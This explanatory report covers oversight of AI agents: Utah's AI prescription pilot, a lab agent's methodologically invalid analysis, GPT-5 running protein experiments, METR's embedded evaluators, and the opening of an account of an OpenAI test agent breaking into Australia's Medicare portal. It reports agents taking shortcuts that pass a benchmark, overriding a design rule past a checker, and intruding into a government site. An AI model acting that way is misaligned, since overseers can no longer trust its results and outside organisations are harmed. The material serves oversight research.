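The pilot was still in phase one after about seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. In July 2026 the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. The first term ran to October 2026. The AI office says in its FAQ that continuing beyond that date requires a new decision, but does not announce one.

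### Access, missed medication and clinical judgement

Supporters of the pilot point first to patients who struggle to see a doctor. The AI office's memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also cites research linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. A renewal service could prevent only some of these deaths and spending, because it doesn't help people who forget their tablets or stop taking them on purpose. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug.

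The memo's better argument compares the pilot with current practice. Covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's records alone. Critics want Doctronic to have each patient's full medical record. The office replied that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help and hold the AI to a standard that several existing channels don't meet. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or offer them a free video appointment, and write down the reason if they decline. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, and that pharmacists and emergency doctors can at least see the patient in person.

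On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They wrote that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. The board is only advisory and could not stop the pilot, but it has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

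The state's reply is a good defence of phase one but a weaker defence of the later phases, which worry the doctors most. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It also pointed out that a refill request can be the moment when someone notices that a condition is getting worse. Supporters can answer that the trial exists to collect the missing evidence, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026) calls the trial's safeguards meaningful. But the AI office has scheduled most measures of benefit for the later phases, so the decision to let doctors step back will rest mainly on agreement rates and the absence of reported harm.

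Utah can waive only its own rules, so federal law is a separate problem. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts told the Associated Press that Doctronic's AI does this. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the version of the story on a Utah radio station's site, adds that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot can therefore continue, but the legal question remains unsettled and the FDA could change its mind.

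### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah agreed not to enforce the requirement for a medical licence when an AI agent renews prescriptions. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that the state had in effect given a licence to something that isn't human. However, a licence ties a person to professional duties and to a board that can punish failures, and doctors ordinarily carry malpractice insurance as well. An AI agent doing the same task has none of these, so somebody has to assign each one.

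Doctronic's contract with the state requires it to follow the escalation procedures, report to the AI office every month, and disclose complaints and any harm it learns of. The state's main sanction is to end the contract, after which the ordinary licensing rules apply again.

The October 2025 agreement requires Doctronic to have sufficient financial resources but has no insurance clause. The AI office now says in its FAQ that, before enrolling a patient, companies must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or self-insure. A company that self-insures pays claims out of its own funds, so an injured patient can recover only what the company is able to pay. The office mentions no minimum amount. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

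Patients kept the right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service included limits on the company's liability. In a May memo, months after the pilot began, the AI office noted that one clause said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. Its FAQ now says that companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

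The AI office describes the doctor named on the prescription as the accountable practitioner behind every order. Yet under the 2025 agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal was to be named on it. In phases two and three, that doctor may not have seen the renewal before the patient took the drug. An injured patient could still sue, which might leave the doctor in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, answering for a decision made by someone else's software. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that it is unclear whether the company will bear the responsibility a signing doctor normally has, because courts have hardly considered the question.

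Other states may not accept Utah's arrangement. The law firm Quarles, in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, notes that licensing laws are written for human license holders and that Oregon now bars any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. A pharmacy in another state may not know whether an AI renewal from Utah is valid.

In the later phases of Utah's pilot, a doctor's name can go on a renewal that no doctor has checked. Courts have been stricter with lawyers. Anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the two had signed it without doing the research or checking the cases. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI, but the lawyer who signed still had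 a duty to check the filing.

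## AI agents analysing data in a computational biology laboratory

Scientists often cannot look up the correct value of a number that an AI agent has computed from their data, as a lawyer can look up a cited decision, because they ran the analysis to find a number nobody knew. They have to judge the result largely by how the agent reached it. Passi and Singh watched a laboratory struggle with this during the fieldwork behind their four conditions of oversight.

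In this computational biology laboratory, biologists and computer scientists were testing how well AI agents do ordinary research work. The agents included Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The team wanted to know whether an agent could complete a well-defined task using methods that scientists would accept as sound.

The team built a benchmark, a set of repeatable tasks with criteria for scoring them. The tasks came from everyday laboratory work, such as computing a summary statistic, drawing a plot or updating a results file. The researchers fixed the conditions in advance so that they could repeat a task with different agents, versions and prompts. They examined the outputs, logs and failures after each run rather than watching the agents continuously.

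The fieldwork is a qualitative study of one anonymous team and gives no failure rates, so it is weak evidence of how often agents fail. The main case rests on notes from meetings in October 2025 with the project's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, and newer models may avoid the same mistakes. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than research, since somebody already knows roughly what the answer should be. But one well-described case is enough to show that an agent can reach a correct result by an invalid method.

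### One fly in place of the group

In the experiment, fruit flies moved about while a small light turned on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame of the video. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off by computing an average for each fly and then averaging across flies. This method gives every fly the same weight, even if the software tracked some for longer.

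The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the benchmark's tolerance, and the team at first thought it had succeeded. When the researchers reviewed its steps, they found what Ryo called a "numerically right but methodologically wrong" result. The agent had picked one fly with many labelled frames and used that fly's data for the whole group. The fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average.

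Invented numbers for four flies show how this can happen. Speeds are in millimetres per second.

| | Light off | Light on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fly B | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| Fly C | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Fly D | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Average of all four flies | 5 | 10.25 | 5.25 |
| Agent's answer, using only fly C | 5 | 10 | 5 |

If the benchmark accepts any figure within 0.5 of the expected one, all three of the agent's figures pass. The scoring program receives only those figures, and either procedure could have produced them, so the score doesn't show which one the agent followed. A tolerance of 0.1 would catch the shortcut here, but it would miss the same shortcut on a fly even closer to the average, and it might reject sound analyses that handled noise in the data differently.

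The agent was also lucky in which fly it analysed. With fly A, it would have reported that the light had no effect, and with fly B, it would have reported an effect twice the true average.

Even the lucky answer leaves out how differently the four flies responded, which a biologist needs to know. The standard deviation in the last column is 4.5, so the standard error of the average is 4.5/√4 = 2.25, which is large next to an effect of 5.25. Four copies of fly C would show no variation, making an uncertain effect look exact.

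A better benchmark could require agents to report the variation as well as the average. It could also test whether the answer changes when the data change. If fly B's speed with the light on doubled to 36, the group average should rise by 4.5, but an answer based on fly C would not change. Both tests would expose this shortcut, but the benchmark's designers would have to think of the shortcut first.

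Passi and Singh describe a method as an agreed and often validated way of doing a task, which lets other scientists reproduce or dispute the result. An agent invents and revises its procedure as it goes, and its assumptions may not appear in the finished output. Human scientists improvise too, and a phrase like "removed outliers" in a published paper can hide a lot of judgement, but a colleague can usually explain why they excluded a particular fly from the analysis. A model's later explanation of its own steps may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

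### Labels that are one frame out

In another task, the agent had to decide when a walking fly's leg was planted on the ground ("stance") and when it was moving through the air ("swing"). The analysis ran as follows:

1. Tracking software records the position of each leg tip in every frame.
2. The agent converts the positions into velocities and smooths out the noise.
3. It applies a cutoff of 20 millimetres per second. Below that, the leg counts as planted, and above it as moving.
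4. It uses a second file to find the frames in which the fly was walking and discards the other labels, because a leg movement means something different when a fly is grooming.

The error Ryo described can arise when data pass between files or programming languages. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another language common in laboratories, numbers it 1. If the agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbering, every label can shift by one frame, and the code still runs without an error message.

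If the camera takes 100 frames a second and each leg swings for five frames and stands for five, a one-frame shift makes two labels in every ten wrong, one at each change between swing and stance. But on a plot covering two seconds, the shift moves everything by only one two-hundredth of the width, so the plot still looks plausible.

Ryo checked this kind of analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. The check takes moments and might reveal, for example, that the agent had plotted the wrong points on the body. It would miss the one-frame shift, because the lines can still alternate when the labels have moved. A short test file in which a leg lifts at frame 50 would catch the shift, since the label would change one frame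 too early or too late.

Ryo could also see the fixed cutoff as a line on the graph. He accepted that a trained classifier, which could take account of posture and neighbouring frames, might be equally valid, but he would have found its decisions harder to inspect.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Passi and Singh distinguish three oversight practices by when they happen. Post-hoc auditing reviews an agent's work after it is done, real-time monitoring follows the work as it happens, and steering sets limits and gives guidance before the work begins.

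Auditing revealed that one fly had been used to represent the group. The researchers had the logs and the expertise to interpret them, and they looked closely at a run that had passed. Few laboratories could do this for everything an agent produces. The five agents' 90 messages about presidents' birthplaces total 7,230 words and would take about half an hour to read. Auditing 100 such runs would take about 50 hours, and the logs might still not show why the agents chose a tool or relaxed a constraint. An audit can also come too late, after colleagues have built on the result.

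Monitoring could stop an error before it spreads. The laboratory had no live monitoring system, but Passi and Singh treat Ryo's plot as a model for one, because the plot draws attention to a sign that matters for the method. They argue that a scrolling log of everything the agent does is much less useful. In the first task, displaying the number of flies in the average would probably have been enough to catch the error, since the number would have been one. The frame shift is harder to monitor because it produces no obvious visual sign.

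Steering could have prevented both errors, with a prompt that required a separate average for each fly and stated how each file numbers its frames. Members of the laboratory disagreed about how much guidance a prompt should include. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for reading the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that a good score would reflect the prompt writer's competence more than the agent's.

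Detailed instructions make more sense outside a benchmark, where they can't spoil a test. But the scientist then has to foresee the likely mistakes and do much of the planning that the agent was supposed to take over. Detailed instructions can also make a run more expensive. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt than with the minimal one, but it used more tokens, the units of text that determine the price of a run. Ryo had expected the minimal prompt to produce more output, because the agent would have to explore.

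All three practices take time and authority that an individual user may not have. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to treat a departure from sound method as an incident, as they would a security breach, and to decide in advance who can demand a rerun or contest a result before others rely on it. Laboratories especially need such rules because nothing alerts them when an analysis uses the wrong method. In this case the shortcut would only have inflated a benchmark score, but in a real study its result could have ended up in a published paper.

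### When papers arrive faster than people can read them

Peer review is a form of scientific oversight in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Reviewers of a fruit-fly study would normally see the results and a description of the method. If the laboratory's researchers believed the agent had averaged every fly, they would write that in the paper, and a reviewer without the code or logs would have little reason to doubt it.

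In theoretical computer science the proof is in the paper, so reviewers can in principle check everything, but the number of papers makes this difficult. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. In November 2026, the organisers' public list showed 1,665 submissions for the 2027 meeting. If every paper gets three reviews, each of the 99 programme committee members would have about 50 to write, compared with about 24 for 800 papers, although outside reviewers do some of the work.

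The committee had anticipated this. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, it wrote that AI tools make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and that authors who do so probably couldn't explain their results at the conference. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. It adopted the rules by vote and calls them experiments. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Authors give their names, whereas some conferences keep them anonymous, and the organisers publish every submission. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose how. The STOC call for papers adds that every author must be human and that authors are fully responsible for the contents.

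STOC requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides and editing, but a human author has to give the talk and show their own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The video tests whether anyone responsible for the paper knows what is in it, which reviewers cannot learn from the text when a model could have written all of it. But an author could rehearse an explanation prepared by AI, and reviewers cannot question the author through a recording. A nervous speaker with an excellent proof may also be at a disadvantage. Watching every video once would take nearly 700 hours, so reviewers will probably watch only those for papers that look suspicious, as the committee suggests.

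Disclosure is a less demanding form of oversight. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should make detailed disclosure mandatory. The essay opens with an example disclosure that lists the tasks a model helped with, such as finding legal precedents and recalling forgotten words, and states that a human did all the writing. A reviewer can use such a statement to decide where to look more closely, but it depends on the author's honesty and isn't evidence that the result is right.

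Other conferences have chosen differently. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, allows each author 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. AISTATS, which covers AI and statistics, lets authors use AI but forbids reviewers to generate their reviews with it. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) observes that AI can improve reviewing as well as research and proposes separate tracks for submissions. The organisers of FOCS, another leading theory conference, are still asking researchers what to change, and *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio) is open until January 2027.

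### Who gets credit for a proof

Mathematicians are arguing about what their profession should reward. In June 2026, a group of researchers proposed rules to keep AI from overpowering humans in mathematics (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). The International Mathematical Union endorsed their *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*.

In September, Tao (2026) published a sharper statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then slowly discuss and simplify that insight until, ideally, students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies now rush to announce solutions, often without a proper account of the new ideas or the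 earlier work behind them. The signatories fear that results will accumulate while the exchange of ideas between mathematicians breaks down.

Volunteers have already taken on some of this repair work. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public repository where mathematicians fix incomplete citations and unclear passages in the write-ups of proofs that OpenAI released in October.

Thousands of people endorsed the declaration within days, but Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, did not. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but objects to ranking understanding above problem-solving. He says that many mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He has had early access to OpenAI's models but no payment from the company.

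Two further replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, finds it strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently when universities have spent decades rewarding people for output. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answers that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested.

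Doğan's objection matters most for oversight. As long as hiring committees count papers, a young researcher who spends a month understanding an AI-generated proof may lose out to one who submits three more papers. Several proposals would change that incentive. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations" comparable to the credit traditionally given for new proofs. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) recommends that departments give more weight to talks, discussions and oral examinations in hiring. Both ideas reward something a person has to demonstrate, but they need experts' time, which is already scarce because of the large number of papers.

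### Proofs that a computer can check

Nguyen's reply is strongest for proofs that a computer has checked. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps under fixed rules, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. Readers have to trust the checking program, but not the person or AI agent that wrote the proof.

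Lean checks every step of the argument, so an agent cannot pass by reaching a true statement through invalid reasoning. The fruit-fly benchmark had that weakness because its scoring program checked only the final figures.

It also allows verification on a scale that no human reader could manage. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, which he had produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the announcement filled four pages and the formal proof 17 million lines of Lean. Reading the formal proof at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

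A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released Lean-verified proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979, within hours of each other. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proofs settle a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem by showing that no fast method exists for computing a quantity called the permanent of a large table of numbers.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If an agent used a slightly wrong definition, Lean could accept a correct proof of a different theorem. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so people can focus on the small part of the work that most needs their attention. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't provide the understanding that the Fields medallists want, or credit the earlier mathematicians whose ideas the proof uses.

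Most scientific claims are about the world and can't be derived from axioms. Lean could in principle verify that a program averages speeds fly by fly and matches frame numbers correctly, but not that the tracking software followed the correct leg or that the flies in the video were typical. To check those, biologists need to inspect the recordings and repeat the experiment with more animals.

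## AI running experiments in automated laboratories and AI companies

The agents in the fruit-fly study analysed data that people had collected. In an automated laboratory, an AI model also decides which experiments to run next, and robots carry them out. At AI companies, agents write code, test changes to a model and use the results to plan further tests. In both settings the plan changes as results come in, so a person who approved the original plan may know little about what the system is doing a month later.

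### Six rounds of protein experiments

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had found a cheaper way to make a protein. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. A laboratory mixes DNA that encodes the protein with an extract of broken-open bacteria, then adds salts, sugars and other ingredients. The ingredients interact, so the best mixture is hard to predict. The test protein was green fluorescent protein, which laboratories use as a benchmark because its glow shows how much protein a mixture has produced.

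Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. GPT-5 designed a batch of plates. Each plate had 384 small wells, with room for 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus controls.
2. A program checked every design against fixed rules on layout, controls, volumes and available ingredients, and rejected designs that broke them.
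3. Ginkgo's software turned accepted designs into instructions for robots in Boston, which mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the glow.
4. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next batch.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates that GPT-5 had designed. The paper reports 29,527 different mixtures on them, although its figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. The whole project covered about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates.

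The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre. The $698 comes from another team's published figures, so the two recipes were not tested side by side. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced only six in amounts visible in a standard laboratory test.

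### What people still did

In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) cautions against giving AI all the credit. Ginkgo's staff wrote every robot protocol, prepared the extract, the DNA and the other ingredients, and loaded them into the machines. They also retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes. The tubes generally gave higher yields than the plates, and the $422 figure comes from them.

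Staff also changed the experiment between rounds. GPT-5 criticised the variation between copies of the same mixture in its first notebook entries, so staff adjusted the stock solutions. When it kept suggesting new ingredients, staff asked it to rank its suggestions and bought the ones they could find for sale. Before the fourth round, they switched to a different DNA design, improved the extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and the paper containing the $698 recipe. Costs then fell sharply, but so much had changed at once that it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from GPT-5.

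The protocol also normally fixed extract and DNA, which account for over 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, at lower levels than that recipe used. The earlier recipe costs $1,676 a litre and the new one about $1,283 ($422 per gram × 3.04 grams per litre). By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, using less extract and DNA accounts for about $330 of the roughly $390 difference. GPT-5's contribution was finding mixtures that made more protein from less of these expensive materials.

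Smith and colleagues found serious design flaws in two of the 480 plates, or about 0.4%. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the checking program failed to reject the design. Staff then tightened the rule. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells, so no protein formed. A plate that produces nothing is easy to notice, but a flawed method with plausible results, like the one that used a single fly for the whole group, could have been missed in this count.

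### Approving a plan that will change

Institutions that work with genetically modified organisms usually have a biosafety committee. In the United States, long-standing guidelines require one at institutions that receive National Institutes of Health funding for such work. The committee must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Scientists describe the organisms, DNA and procedures they plan to use, and the committee checks that the containment, facilities and training are adequate. Scientists may not start riskier work until the committee approves it.

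Dual-use reviewers assess whether someone could misuse the results of legitimate research to cause harm. They compare a proposal with official lists of dangerous pathogens, toxins and worrying outcomes, such as a disease that spreads more easily. They weigh the benefits against the risks and can ask for safer methods or tighter security. In May 2025 an executive order required US officials to revise or replace the national policy for these reviews.

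Companies that make DNA add another check by screening orders. They compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Staff examine any match and can refuse the order. Screening works only when an experiment needs new DNA. In the protein experiment, Ginkgo's staff supplied the DNA and GPT-5 varied the mixture around it, so a screener would have had nothing new to check in most rounds.

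A committee or dual-use reviewer approves what the proposal describes. A proposal for the first round of the protein experiment would have left out the more than 20 ingredients GPT-5 later suggested, the different DNA design and the model's access to the internet. These changes mattered little because the fluorescent protein was harmless, but similar changes to an experiment with a pathogen could alter the risk. A committee that met once a month also could not have reviewed each of the last three rounds without delaying the work, because they took two months in total.

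Human scientists also change their plans, and biosafety rules already require them to report significant changes. But someone has to notice that a change is significant. A scientist who designs each experiment can usually do this, but a technician loading ingredients for thousands of mixtures that a model designed may not know why the latest batch is different.

A committee could approve limits instead of a plan. It would list the permitted organisms, DNA, ingredients and equipment, software would block everything else, and a person would decide on any request to go beyond the limits. The protein experiment already had points where such limits could be enforced, because GPT-5 could use only listed ingredients and staff had to buy new ones. However, its checking program was mainly meant to ensure that the robots could carry out a design. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein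 synthesis* (2026) leaves biosecurity to the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks.

Limits of this kind can fail because a design can get past a rule, as the buffer error shows, or because permitted ingredients might produce something unforeseen when combined in a new way. A laboratory would therefore also need to pause when results were unexpected, and have someone with the expertise to interpret them.

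### Safeguards before autonomy

Tang, Jin and colleagues argue in *Risks of AI Scientists* (2025) that developers should put safeguards ahead of greater autonomy. They point out that harm can come from a malicious user or from a well-meaning one whose request leads to a dangerous step. The model may lack specialist safety knowledge, overlook a hazard late in a long plan or misuse a tool. Such mistakes can be harder to undo in a laboratory than in software, because an escaped pathogen can't be recovered the way a deleted file often can. The paper proposes training and licensing for users, safer models, and systems that learn the consequences of their actions, for example in simulations, before they can do damage.

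One reply is that developers learn which safeguards work by running these systems, and that waiting would delay medical research if cheaper experiments would speed it up. The protein experiment gives this reply some support. Smith and colleagues believe that barring GPT-5 from writing robot protocols helped it by letting it focus on the biology. Staff also found the gap in their volume rule only after a faulty plate had run.

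But the experiment used safe materials, and nobody was trying to defeat the checks. The result is good evidence for letting AI run harmless experiments under tight limits, which Tang and colleagues could accept, but it offers little support for loosening the limits on dangerous experiments.

### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies don't need robots for most of their experiments, so agents can take over more of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which may overstate Claude's role or miss decisions that people made elsewhere. A steady bias would distort the size of the share more than its growth.

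The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how fast research is moving. If Claude's 26% took no time and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, the work would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if people spend much of their time checking Claude's results.

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear goals and results that someone can score, so the estimate may not apply to more open-ended work.

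Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site, reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Their main measure, a score that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

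The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of two, and the share of the speed-up due to AI is a judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report as a sign that AI may soon be able to drive its own improvement, known as recursive self-improvement. METR's range is too wide to support a date for this, but even its lower values would leave less time to test each generation of models before the next.

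Anthropic's public risk report in August covered the dangers of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside readers of the August report would have had little basis for raising that doubt.

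### What Anthropic removed from the report

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said, in an explanation METR quotes, that the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

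Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding the missing pages: if they explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could make the problem worse. But the same material would be valuable to competitors, so commercial interest and public safety both favour secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced the decision. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it.

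The chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, refusing to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess, and says Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Letting the committee or a government institute read the material in confidence would give someone outside the arrangement a chance to check it while protecting it from competitors.

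### Assessors inside the companies

METR's assessment is an early example of placing outside assessors inside the company, a remedy that both Anthropic and OpenAI are trying. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using the model internally for months, and testing the model alone would not show whether the company's monitoring worked. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research now does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing holds regardless.

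In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can use company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, although bank examiners have legal powers and METR relies on an agreement with the company it assesses. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

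OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed task:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
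- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI are the easiest to compare:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
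|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
| Publication | Its own risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
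| Openness about redactions | METR can disclose them and say whether important findings depended on them | Apollo Research can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's rules on conversations with staff are stricter than the table suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's account of them. If an employee tells an assessor about a problem, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may say so. The requirement protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but also gives it some control over evidence that could embarrass it. OpenAI can also ask for publication to be delayed.

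OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but he welcomes it and considers the four organisations good choices. Limited access may be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a particular set of tests measures deception. It is less suitable for finding unexpected problems, because an employee can follow a surprising clue into another team's records, but an assessor with a fixed scope has to ask permission.

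Evaluators have difficulty staying independent even when they have broad access. Anthropic says they should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its November assessment but used Anthropic's models for free. METR discloses on its website that several AI companies have given it such help. An assessor that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to avoid a public dispute, but METR reported the redactions, which suggests that this pressure has not silenced it.

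Embedded assessors can still find problems a company has missed. METR reports that an outside review in October found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Of the four conditions for oversight, these arrangements mainly improve knowledge and observation. Control and timely intervention stay with the company, which decides whether to fix a weakness, stop a training run or delay a release.

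## The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal

An AI agent still in testing can also affect organisations that have no dealings with its developer. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while looking for a health statistic. OpenAI found out in August and told the government in September.

The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, uses the site to publish totals for groups of people.

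### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Gibson (2026) quotes much of its account in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. During training and evaluation, OpenAI gives its models research questions on many subjects so that they learn to find and interpret public information. One question was how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The model working on it was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

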